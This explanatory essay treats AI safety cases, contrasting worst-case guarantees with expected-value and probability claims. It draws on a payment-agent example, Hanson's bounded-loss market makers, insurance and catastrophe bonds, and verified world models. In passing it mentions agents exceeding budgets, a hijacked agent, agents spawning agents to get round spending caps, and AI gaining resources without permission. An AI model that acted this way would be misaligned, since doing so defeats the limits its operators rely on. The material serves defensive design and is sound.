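# Outcome-independent guarantees and expected-value arguments in AI safety cases

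## Two kinds of safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and governments have been working out how to write them for AI systems. The top-level claim in a safety case is about harm, and it can take two forms. A developer can give a guarantee that harm will stay below a limit in every outcome within stated conditions, whatever the AI does, or make an expected-value argument that serious harm is improbable or that harm is small on average.

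### What goes into a safety case

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without a person approving each step, pay its suppliers. The harm is money sent to the wrong place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and its setting, here this model with these tools and these bank accounts for the next twelve months. The objective is the top-level claim, say that wrong payments will cost the company no more than $10,000 in the year. The argument splits that claim into subclaims that together imply it: the agent can draw on one account only, the account starts with $10,000, the bank refuses any payment above the balance, and the company never tops the account up to replace lost money. The evidence for these subclaims might include the bank's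 terms, a list of the agent's credentials, and a trial in which testers told the agent to overdraw and the bank refused.

Buhl and colleagues add that a reviewer should presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so any gap in the argument counts against the developer. They also want the top-level claim to be about outcomes. "We tested the agent with the best available methods" doesn't meet that standard, because it describes the developer's work and a system can still fail however much work was done.

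A published example for AI has much the same written form. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template about cyberattacks. Its top-level claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. The first is that there is no realistic setting in which the system would help attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards off. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks.

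### Why AI developers borrowed the form

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform explosion in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators began to set goals and require operators to show how their plants met them, because detailed rules fall behind the technology in a fast-changing industry.

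Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, fits that description well. Buhl and colleagues argue that experts do not yet know exactly which rules would make such models safe and that developers know far more about their own systems than regulators do. There are also few enough developers for a regulator to read each case carefully. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly says it works on safety cases because developers take different approaches to safety and each can build a case to suit its own. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from release to training, and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts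 that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Two months later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety, including the lack of thresholds for acceptable risk and of evidence of safety before release.

Some safety engineers think the AI field has borrowed safety cases badly from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release, whereas in the older industries the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Industries adopted safety cases because they looked sensible, and Habli and colleagues also report that critics find little robust evidence that they work as a regulatory method.

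### The two claims written out

Let ω stand for one outcome, a complete way the year could turn out, including everything the agent does and how the bank, the suppliers and any thieves respond. Let L(ω) be the loss in that outcome. A region R is a set of outcomes that stated assumptions fix. "The bank never honours a payment above the balance" is one such assumption, and it removes from R every outcome in which the bank does. A guarantee is then the claim that

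L(ω) ≤ B for every ω in R,

where B is a limit stated in advance. An expected-value argument claims that

E[L] ≤ ε,

where E[L] is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability, or else that

P(L > B) ≤ δ,

which means that the chance of a loss above B is at most δ. A claim in this last form is a probability bound.

The guarantee contains no probabilities. If one manager expects a single wrong payment a year and another expects a thousand, both must still accept the guarantee if they accept the assumptions that fix R, but they could not both accept the same figure for E[L].

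The early papers on AI safety cases state their top-level claim as a probability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale that the chance of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during a deployment window is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues give as a sample objective a chance below 10⁻⁷ a year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The acceptable figure is unsettled, and if the deployment window is a year, these two illustrative thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand.

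Absolute wording doesn't reliably show which kind of claim a developer is making. In what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, the developer concludes that AI systems cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. This sounds like a guarantee over the region of realistic settings, but the developer supports it with tests. A red team (people who play the attacker) devises tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and the developer shows that the systems fail at them even after extra training. Clymer and colleagues concede that the red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so the tests only sample the outcomes that a guarantee would have to cover in full.

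### A proved probability is still a probability

Mathematicians often call a probability bound a guarantee when a theorem proves it, even if the bound allows some chance of failure. One example comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that stay acceptable when the data are uncertain, which *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reviews. Suppose the uncertain quantities in a plan vary independently, within known limits and symmetrically around their expected values. If a planner protects the plan against all deviations inside a set of size s, the plan meets its constraint with probability at least 1 − e^(−s²/2). For s = 3 that is about 98.9%, so the constraint could still fail up to about one time in ninety. If the quantities move together, as prices do in a crash, the theorem does not apply and no longer supports the 98.9% figure.

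*Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) concludes that when a constraint must hold without exception, a probabilistic guarantee is not enough, and the planner has to protect against every value the uncertain quantities can take. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) notes that the two kinds of claim coincide when the permitted chance of violation is zero, because a probability constraint then becomes an ordinary robust one. Someone must still decide which values are possible, and that decision defines the region over which the constraint has to hold.

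The same thing happens with AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, suggests requirements such as "the chance that the agent reads data without first authenticating is below 0.01". A model checker, a program that works through the possible runs of a mathematical model, can rigorously verify such a requirement for the model. But the model is a table of step-to-step probabilities learned from records of earlier runs. If the agent later meets different inputs, the table may be wrong, and the agent may then exceed the 0.01 limit despite the verification.

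The survey favors probabilities because language models are random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. That is a good reason for claims about what the agent will choose to do, but a weaker one for claims about what its surroundings will allow it to do.

### The payment agent in numbers

The agent makes 20,000 payments a year. The company estimates from its records that 0.1% of them go wrong and that a wrong payment costs $400 on average. It should therefore expect 20 wrong payments a year, for an expected loss of 20 × $400 = $8,000. If the company has set ε at $10,000, the expected-value argument succeeds, but it puts no ceiling on the actual loss.

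Yearly losses can vary in very different ways around the same expected loss of $8,000. If every wrong payment at one company costs exactly $400 and errors occur independently, the loss exceeds $10,000 when there are 26 or more errors. This happens in about 11% of years, and the loss almost never goes far beyond that. If instead 999 in 1,000 wrong payments at a second company cost $300 and the remaining one costs $100,300, the mean is still $400 and the expected loss is still $8,000. The chance of losing more than $10,000 falls to about 2%, so the second company looks safer on a probability bound with B = $10,000. But it loses more than $100,000 in roughly one year in fifty, and two years of its records would most likely not include a $100,300 payment.

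A prefunded account does not depend on any of this. The company puts $10,000 into an account at the start of the year, and the agent can make payments only from that account. Somebody checks each payment afterwards, and the company replaces the money only if the payment was correct. Otherwise, it writes the money off as a loss. The balance, the unchecked payments and the losses so far always add up to $10,000. The balance cannot fall below zero, so the losses cannot exceed $10,000.

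That reasoning doesn't depend on the 0.1% or the $400. It holds even if the agent gets every payment wrong or a thief has taken it over. The drawback for the company is that the agent can run out of money. If every wrong payment costs $400, the 25th error empties the account, which happens in about 16% of years, and suppliers then go unpaid.

### What is left at the edge of the region

The $10,000 cap holds only if the bank refuses overdrafts, the agent has no other credentials, and the person checking payments never marks a wrong one as correct. Such a mistake would lead the company to refill the account after a real loss, and the year's losses could then exceed $10,000. Outcomes that break any of these assumptions lie outside R, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

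A guaranteed spending limit for an AI agent depends on assumptions. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and describes a remedy that reserves an upper estimate of each call's cost in advance and refuses any call that would break the cap. The proof's stated assumptions include that the estimate really is an upper bound and that the model provider keeps to its own limit on output length. *Agent Contracts* (2026) separates soft enforcement, where a prompt states the agent's remaining budget, from hard enforcement, where an outside monitor halts the agent regardless of its behaviour. Only hard enforcement can support a guarantee, but its control of cost is approximate because the monitor can measure what a call consumed only after the call has finished.

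*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a worse case. Its developers proved bounds on agent spending, then found a defect in their own software of the kind the proofs were meant to exclude. An operator could read the limit, but no code enforced it. The paper reports that everything an operator could have inspected was correct, and that asking which test fails if somebody deletes the enforcement would have exposed the fault. Because the enforcement was missing, the assumption behind the region was false in every run.

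So a company with a guarantee still needs to know how much the outcomes outside R contribute. The expected loss splits into two parts, one for each side of the edge:

E[L] = E[L | R]·P(R) + E[L | outside R]·P(outside R).

Here E[L | R] is the average loss among outcomes inside the region. The loss there never exceeds B, so its average cannot exceed B either, and therefore

E[L] ≤ B·P(R) + E[L | outside R]·P(outside R).

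Suppose the cap has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the average loss when it fails is $250,000. Both figures are invented for illustration. The bound is then $10,000 × 0.99 + $250,000 × 0.01 = $9,900 + $2,500 = $12,400. Other values give very different bounds.

| Chance that the cap fails | Average loss if it fails | Bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $250,000 | $10,240 |
| 1% | $250,000 | $12,400 |
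| 10% | $250,000 | $34,000 |
| 1% | $2,000,000 | $29,900 |
| 10% | $2,000,000 | $209,000 |

The $12,400 bound is higher than the $8,000 expected loss that the company first calculated, but the $8,000 is right only if the error rate and the mean loss are right. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss without a cap would be $80,000, while the bound with the cap would still be $12,400, provided the two figures for outside the region stayed the same. The company now has to estimate the probability that its cap works instead of the error rate across 20,000 payments. It also has to estimate how bad a failure would be, which is often the harder of the two estimates to defend. If a second, wider limit applies, such as the company being unable to lose more than its entire bank balance of $2,000,000, the company can use that figure instead of estimating the loss, as in the last two rows of the table.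 It then has to defend only its estimate of the chance of failure.

The same split turns any guarantee into a probability bound once someone assigns a probability to its assumptions. A loss above B can happen only outside the region R, so P(L > B) ≤ P(outside R).

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) apply the same division to aircraft software in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, replacing loss with failure and setting the limit to zero. Software without faults never fails. Let p be the probability that the software is free of faults, and q the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight. The chance of failure on a random flight is (1 − p)·q. The chance of getting through n flights without failure is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ, where the first term does not shrink as n grows.

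That matters a great deal over a long run. If p = 0.99 and q = 1 in 10,000, the chance of failure is one in a million per flight, and the chance of getting through a million flights is 99%. A second program that certainly has a fault and fails at random on one flight in a million has the same chance of failure per flight, but its chance of getting through a million flights is about 37%. The doubt about the first program is whether it has a fault at all, and flying more does not change that. The payment company has the same advantage to the extent that its region depends on fixed facts, such as how the bank's software treats overdrafts. If the assumption can fail anew each year, say because a new employee might share a password, a 1% annual chance of failure compounds to nearly 10% over ten years.

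### Strength, width and confidence

A summary for a board of directors might say, "We are 99% sure that the agent will not lose more than $10,000." This could mean at least three things. It could be a probability bound on the year's loss, with δ = 1%. It could mean that losses never exceed $10,000 while the cap works, and that the cap works with probability 99%. Or it could mean that the writer has an argument for an absolute limit and gives it a 99% chance of being sound. A director who wanted to improve matters would reduce the agent's errors in the first case, secure the account in the second, and get someone else to check the reasoning in the third.

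A claim is stronger when its B, ε or δ is smaller. Putting $5,000 in the account instead of $10,000 strengthens the guarantee without changing the region. The width of the region depends on the assumptions. To cover outcomes in which a thief steals the finance director's password, the company would have to add a control, such as a second signature, or accept a larger B. There is a trade-off between strength and width, and width is easier to overlook. Anybody can obtain a guarantee with B = 0 by letting R contain only the outcomes in which no payment goes wrong. That guarantee is true but useless, because P(outside R) is then close to one. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by setting much of the region themselves through the design basis, which is the set of accidents that a plant must be shown to withstand.

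A wide region can make a plan too cautious. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* notes that a planner who protects against every possible value never violates the constraint, but accepts a worse plan to cover the very unlikely case in which all the uncertain quantities take their worst values at once. For example, if the payment company kept the account so small that even simultaneous fraud, software failure and careless checking could not hurt the company, the agent would hardly be able to pay anyone.

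Confidence in a claim is a separate matter, because an argument can be mistaken even when its assumptions hold. For example, the calculation that the account's losses will stay below $10,000 might have left out bank charges. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record: the forecast is for sun tomorrow, and such forecasts come true 19 times in 20. They say developers can choose between claiming that a system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker argument, and claiming that the chance of harm above some number of dollars or lives is no more than a few per cent, with a stronger one. The form of the two claims does not determine which is better evidence of safety. The company with the prefunded account can support a strong claim with a short argument, mainly because its loss is a sum of money held in one place.

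## Bounding the loss by design: market makers, spending caps and insurance

A prefunded account limits losses because it can run out of money, but the people who depend on it then go unpaid. Economists have designed a trading mechanism that also limits losses but never runs out of money. Its operator trades any quantity with anyone at any time, including people who know far more than the operator, and can still calculate the largest possible loss before the first trade. The proof of this limit takes a few lines and uses no forecast.

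### A market that always quotes a price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on a future event. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain by buying at any price below $0.70. As people trade on what they know, the price comes to reflect their combined forecast.

Ordinary markets need a buyer and a seller at the same moment, which is a problem for obscure questions. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Robin Hanson (2003) describes a case where a single person has information about an event and all the others are aware of their own ignorance. Nobody will trade with the informed person, so that knowledge never reaches the market. Hanson's remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes prices and takes the other side of every trade. A sponsor funds it and accepts some loss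 as the cost of the forecast.

The sponsor needs to limit that loss. If the program sold Yes at a fixed $0.50, somebody who knew the result would be Yes could buy a million shares and make a $500,000 profit. The price therefore has to rise as people buy, fast enough to keep the sponsor's total loss within the limit.

### Hanson's rule and its loss limit

Suppose there are n possible outcomes and exactly one of them will happen. Let qᵢ be the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold, counted as negative if they have sold more than they bought, and let q be the whole list of these numbers. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule can be written with a cost function,

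C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b),

where the sum runs over all n outcomes and b is a positive number that the operator chooses. A trader whose purchase moves the list from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b).

These prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. When the market opens, nobody holds any shares, so every price is 1/n.

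To find the operator's worst loss, first add up what the traders pay. The first trader pays C(q¹) − C(0), the second pays C(q²) − C(q¹), and so on. The terms in the middle cancel, and the total is C(q) − C(0), where q is now the final list. Since C(0) is the logarithm of n ones added together, times b, it equals b ln n. If outcome i happens, the operator pays out qᵢ dollars. So

loss = qᵢ − C(q) + b ln n.

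The sum inside C(q) contains the term exp(qᵢ/b), and all its other terms are positive. C(q) is therefore larger than b ln exp(qᵢ/b), which is just qᵢ. It follows that

loss < b ln n.

The argument holds regardless of how many trades there were, who made them or why, and how likely each outcome was. In the notation for guarantees, B is b ln n, and the region contains every sequence of trades and every outcome on the list.

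The same algebra gives the exact loss. Because qᵢ − C(q) equals b ln pᵢ, the loss is b ln(n·pᵢ), where pᵢ is the closing price of the outcome that happened. The operator loses most when traders are nearly certain at the close and right, which is also when the forecast is most useful. If pᵢ is below 1/n, the operator makes a profit.

### The rule with b = $100

With two outcomes and b = $100, the limit is 100 × ln 2 = $69.31. A trader who buys 100 shares of Yes when the market opens pays 100 × ln(e + 1) − 69.31 = $62.01. If Yes happens, the trader collects $100 and the operator loses $37.99. Larger purchases bring the loss closer to the limit but never up to it.

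| Shares of Yes bought at the opening | Trader pays | Closing price of Yes | Operator's loss if Yes happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $62.01 | $0.731 | $37.99 |
| 300 | $235.54 | $0.953 | $64.46 |
| 500 | $431.36 | $0.993 | $68.64 |
| 1,000 | $930.69 | $0.99995 | $69.31 |

Now suppose that after the first trader has bought 100 shares of Yes, a second trader buys 100 shares of No for $37.99. The operator has now collected exactly $100 and owes $100 whichever way the event goes, so it breaks even. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (Agrawal, Delage and colleagues, 2009) describes mechanisms of this type as pari-mutuel, meaning that the losers' stakes generally pay the winners, with the sponsor covering only the shortfall.

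### The same market, judged by its average loss

An operator who thinks an event is unlikely can open the market at a lower price. The loss is then b times the logarithm of the winning outcome's closing price divided by its opening price. If Yes opens at $0.01 and b is still $100, the worst case is 100 × ln 100 = $460.52.

Despite its larger maximum loss, this choice can be cheaper on average than the one that caps the loss at $69.31. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a sponsor minimises the expected payment by opening at the sponsor's own beliefs. That payment is then at most b times the entropy of those beliefs, a measure of their uncertainty. For a 1% chance of Yes, this comes to $5.60. The sponsor usually pays about a dollar, and once in a hundred markets pays up to $460.52.

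The expected payment is $5.60 only if the true chance is 1%. If the true chance is 10% and traders find out the result before the market closes, the expected payment is $46.96, but the limit is still $460.52. The operator's beliefs determine the size of the limit because they set the opening price, but the limit holds even if those beliefs are wrong.

### Other cost functions

Hanson's rule belongs to a large family of market makers with the same property. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, allow securities with any bounded payoffs and build the cost function from a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function F defined on a set of allowed prices:

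C(q) = the largest value of x·q − F(x) over all allowed prices x,

where x·q is the value of the traders' holdings at prices x. Let v be the list of what each security pays in the outcome that happens. The operator pays out v·q and has collected C(q) − C(0). If v is itself one of the allowed price lists, then C(q) is at least v·q − F(v), because C(q) is the largest such value. C(0) is minus the lowest value of F. Putting these together,

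loss ≤ F(v) − (lowest value of F).

For Hanson's rule, F(x) is b Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ. It is zero at every possible payoff, and its minimum is −b ln n, at equal prices, so the general formula again gives a loss bound of b ln n.

The general version matters when there are too many outcomes to list. Abernethy and colleagues use the example of a satellite that will fall somewhere on Earth. If a market had a separate share for each of n patches of ground, the operator's loss limit would be b ln n, which grows without bound as the patches get smaller. They instead use three securities, one for each coordinate of the landing point. If F is λ times the squared distance from the centre of the price region, the operator can lose at most λ dollars, even though there are infinitely many possible landing points.

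*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) derives the limit another way, from a market maker's utility function for money. The market maker adjusts its prices so that its expected utility never changes. Its loss is limited if its wealth cannot fall below some minimum. Its loss is also limited if utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, because a huge loss in one outcome would then lower expected utility by more than any gains in other outcomes could raise it. Hanson's rule meets the second condition. A seller with a fixed price is indifferent to risk and meets neither condition, which explains the $500,000 loss above.

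### What a lower limit costs

The operator can make the limit arbitrarily small by lowering b, but each trade then moves the price more. With b = $100, buying 100 shares moves Yes from $0.50 to $0.73. With b = $10, the limit is only $6.93, but the same purchase would push the price to $0.99995 and cost the trader about $93, and few people would want to trade on those terms.

Chen and Pennock measure liquidity as the number of shares it would take to move a price by a dollar at its current rate of change. Under Hanson's rule with two outcomes and b = $100, liquidity is lowest at a price of $0.50, where it is 400 shares. They prove that a two-outcome market maker must risk losing at least one eighth as many dollars as its minimum liquidity in shares, which is $50 for a minimum of 400 shares. A market maker using Hanson's rule risks losing $69.31 because it provides more than 400 shares of liquidity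 at other prices.

They also prove that, among market makers with the same loss limit and smooth, symmetric cost functions, none has more liquidity than another at every price. If you draw the price of a share against the number sold, the loss limit is the area between the curve and the $1 line. Flattening the curve in one place makes trading cheaper there, but the curve must then be steeper somewhere else to keep the same loss limit. Hanson's rule is more liquid than one alternative near $0.50 and less liquid near $0 and $1. Abernethy and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their wider family of market makers, where the worst-case loss rises at least in proportion to the depth of the market.

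### Adding privacy

Prices can reveal what a particular trader did, and so what that trader believes. Differential privacy, a standard protection against this, requires that whatever the market publishes would have been almost as likely if any one trader had made a different trade. A market maker can achieve it by adding random noise to the share totals it publishes.

*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) proves that, under general conditions, a market maker with a cost function can both limit its losses and use noise to protect traders' privacy only if the privacy protection weakens extremely quickly as the number of trades grows. This is because traders can bet against the noise. If noise pushes Yes from $0.50 to $0.53, the next trader can sell at the inflated price and gain about three cents on average. Every trade adds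 new noise, so the operator keeps losing money.

Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, avoid this problem by charging each trader a fee before the operator draws the next piece of noise. The fee is large enough to cover, on average, what other traders can win from that noise. The drawback is that small price errors can go uncorrected. If Yes trades at $0.49 and a trader thinks it should be $0.50, a fee of one cent or more leaves them nothing to gain by correcting the price.

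With the fee alone, the possible loss still grows with the number of traders. More traders require a more liquid market to keep the noise from swamping the prices, and a more liquid market can lose more. With T traders, the limit on the loss grows roughly as (log T)², so going from a thousand traders to a million multiplies it by about four. Frongillo and Waggoner remove this growth by running the market in stages, each for four times as many traders as the last. Each stage opens only when the previous one is full, and by then the fees from the full stage more than cover what the new stage could lose.

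However, the restored limit is weaker than b ln n. It holds for any trading strategy and any outcome of the event, but it limits only the *expected* loss, averaged over the noise, so an unlucky run of noise could cost the operator more. This limit is still much easier to defend than most expected-value arguments, because the operator programmed the random number generator and knows its probabilities exactly.

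### What the proof relies on

The proof for Hanson's rule needs no probabilities, but it does need the market to work as described, which includes having a complete list of outcomes. Suppose an election market lists two candidates and a third one wins. A trader could have sold one share of each listed candidate, receiving $1 for the pair and promising to pay $1 if either won. Neither did, so the trader keeps the dollar. Anyone could have sold 10,000 such pairs without risk, and the operator would have lost $10,000. Adding a share for "anybody else" would prevent this loss. Abernethy and colleagues prove more generally that the loss has no limit if the payoff of any possible outcome lies outside the allowed prices.

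The loss limit also depends on the operator paying on only one outcome. After selling 100 shares of Yes and 100 of No, the operator holds $100. If a dispute over the wording forces the operator to pay both sides, the bill is $200 and the loss of $100 exceeds the $69.31 limit. With more trading, the loss could be far larger. An operator who names the wrong winner and pays only that side stays within the limit, because the proof covers every outcome on the list. The traders who were right lose their winnings, but the guarantee limits only the operator's loss.

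Hanson also requires traders to deposit in advance the most they could lose. Otherwise, one person with two accounts could sell 100 shares of Yes from the first, collect $37.99, and spend it buying the shares back through the second. If Yes happens, the second account collects $100 and the person abandons the first, which owes $100. If No happens, the person has lost nothing. Hanson calls this playing "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt". Requiring cash for every bet would discourage small bets, so Hanson would also accept earlier bets as collateral, provided the market maker can check that they cover the new bet in every outcome.

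Finally, the program has to calculate its prices exactly, which is easy for a handful of questions. With thirty yes-or-no questions and a share for every combination of answers, there are over a billion outcomes. The loss limit is no higher than for thirty separate markets, about $2,079 at b = $100, but Hanson judged in 2003 that computers could not keep exact prices for so many outcomes. If the prices are approximate, a trader who finds a pattern in the errors can keep profiting from it. Hanson suggests running several smaller market makers, each with exact prices, which limits the total loss to the sum of their individual limits.

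The operator's loss stays within its limit even when some traders have inside information. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan, 2014) discusses traders who hear a result first and buy before the operator can change the price. The operator then pays them for acting quickly on the news rather than for forecasting well. The paper presents market makers that reduce these rewards at a scheduled time while keeping the original loss limit.

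### From traders to AI agents

These theorems are about traders, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because a market maker also deals with parties whose knowledge and motives are hidden, and the proofs limit the loss that any behaviour can cause.

A shop might let an AI agent grant refunds of up to $200 each from a fund of $5,000 a month. Like the prefunded account for supplier payments, the fund caps how much dishonest customers can talk the agent into paying, but 25 full-size bad refunds could empty it.

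The shop could borrow the idea of a rising price by limiting each refund to 4% of whatever is left in the fund. The first refund can still be $200, but after 25 maximum refunds the fund holds about $1,800 and the next refund can be at most $72. The fund never quite runs out, and the total still can't exceed $5,000. Refunds shrink steadily instead of stopping suddenly, much as a market maker with a small b stays open but gives traders worse and worse prices.

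Caps on separate agents add up, like the limits on Hanson's smaller market makers. A company with 1,000 agents, each with its own $5,000 fund, can't lose more than $5 million through those funds, even if all the agents run on the same model and the same trick works on all of them. An expected-value argument would have to estimate how likely such a shared failure is, and there may be no data for that. The sum of the caps limits the total loss only if the number of agents is also fixed. An agent that can create other agents with new funds would remove that limit.

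Limits on permissions are harder to turn into limits on loss. If an agent can send at most 50 emails a day, the daily harm from its emails is at most 50 times the worst harm one email can do, but an email containing the customer database might do enormous harm. A market maker doesn't have this problem because a share pays at most $1. Frongillo and Waggoner assume bounded payoffs, and remark that no prediction market could have a bounded loss without them. Removing a permission from an AI agent often gives a clearer guarantee than rationing it. An agent with no access to the customer database can't email it to anyone, unless it can get the data elsewhere.

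### Whose loss has the limit

The $69.31 limit protects only the operator. Traders can lose as much as they choose to stake, and the proof doesn't cover anyone outside the market. This is fine for a prediction market, since the traders agreed to take part, but it is a serious gap in an AI safety case, where the people harmed may have no connection to the developer.

Insurance illustrates the gap. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, and bankruptcy or limited liability caps what the developer pays. For example, a developer might have $200 million in assets and a policy that pays the first $50 million of any claim. These figures are invented and ignore legal costs and other creditors.

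| Total harm | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Left with victims or the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $200 million | $750 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $200 million | $9.75 billion |

The insurer and the developer could each truthfully report a bounded loss to their shareholders, even though the total harm has no bound.

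Lawyers call a party that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that AI may create an extreme version of this problem, because few if any parties could pay after a catastrophe. Being unable to pay also weakens a developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. For example, if a developer with $1 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 million. If it considered only its own losses, it wouldn't spend $2 million a year to remove the risk, even though that is far less than the expected harm to everyone else.

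### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that conventional insurers can't cover extreme AI risks, because there is no stable record of past losses to set prices from and because one disaster could exceed an insurer's capital. It proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a disaster meets conditions written into the bond, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

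Investors put their money in before anything goes wrong, as with a market maker's deposits, and can lose no more than that amount. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund a year and a coupon of 10–14%. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, their payments would support a fund of roughly $350–500 million.

The developers would be paying five to seven times the expected loss, mostly because nobody knows whether 2% is right. If the true figure were 20%, the investors would have made a bad investment, but a fund that had already raised all its money could still pay out in full. An error in the estimate therefore affects the investors first, and then the developers when the bonds come up for renewal.

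The fund's size also caps what victims can get from it. After a $10 billion disaster, a $500 million fund would leave at least $9.5 billion for someone else to pay. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would cover at most half of such a disaster.

Bonds need correct settlement as much as prediction markets do. A bond could pay out when a court awards damages, which is likely to be accurate but slow. It could instead pay out when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. That is faster, but victims would get nothing from the bond if a disaster happened in some other way. A third option is to pay out once AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but it makes other developers share the cost of one developer's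 carelessness.

The AI Frontiers proposal would also tie each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices, which is meant to make disasters less likely. This part of the proposal is an expected-value argument, because the incentive to be careful is only as good as the index's estimate of risk. The limit on investors' losses does not depend on the index.

### Government as the last payer

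Governments have often provided cover where private insurance ends. Trout points to American schemes for terrorism and nuclear power, and argues that governments bear such risks anyway, since they can't credibly promise not to help the victims of a major disaster. The pricing has been crude. Nuclear operators paid a fee based on each plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more carefully didn't lower the fee.

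Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers of AI models above a set computing threshold pay a risk-based fee for each training run. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the risk estimates. Because developers have a reason to understate the danger, the scheme would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. It could also leave out a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. Respondents earn the most by answering honestly only if they expect most of the others to be honest too, and Trout would fine collusion heavily. Even if they all answered honestly, the experts could all be wrong about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

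A government can pay far more than any developer or insurer, but Trout concedes that governments are also judgment-proof in the face of existential risks, meaning they could not pay the damages. No arrangement about who pays can cap a loss of that size, so a guarantee against it would have to limit what the AI system can do.

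## Proofs about AI behaviour and the conditions they need

The proof for Hanson's market maker takes a few lines because one formula sets every price. An AI model has millions or billions of learned numbers in place of a formula, and the harm it does depends on people and machines outside it. To prove that an AI system is safe, a developer needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, a definition of harm, and some way to reason about the model.

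### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows, with a proof or a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

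In one of their examples, an AI system decides which orders a DNA synthesis service accepts. The world model relates DNA sequences to disease. The specification forbids making any sequence that somebody could use to produce a pathogen, and the verifier has to show that the AI system never accepts an order for one.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed" for more than limits that hold in every outcome. They also include a proved upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, and even an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows.

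A proof about the world model applies to the real world only if the model includes every effect that matters to the specification, or overestimates the danger where it is wrong. For example, a customer might order two harmless DNA sequences separately and combine them into a pathogen. If the model treats each order separately, the verifier could correctly prove that the system never breaks the specification, and the customer could still assemble the pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those.

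People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing ways a person might behave and requiring the verifier to check every one. This needs no probabilities, so it can give a guarantee over a region. A longer list widens the region but makes the proof harder. They also suggest allowing for errors in the model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a specification proved over 1,000 steps holds in reality with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

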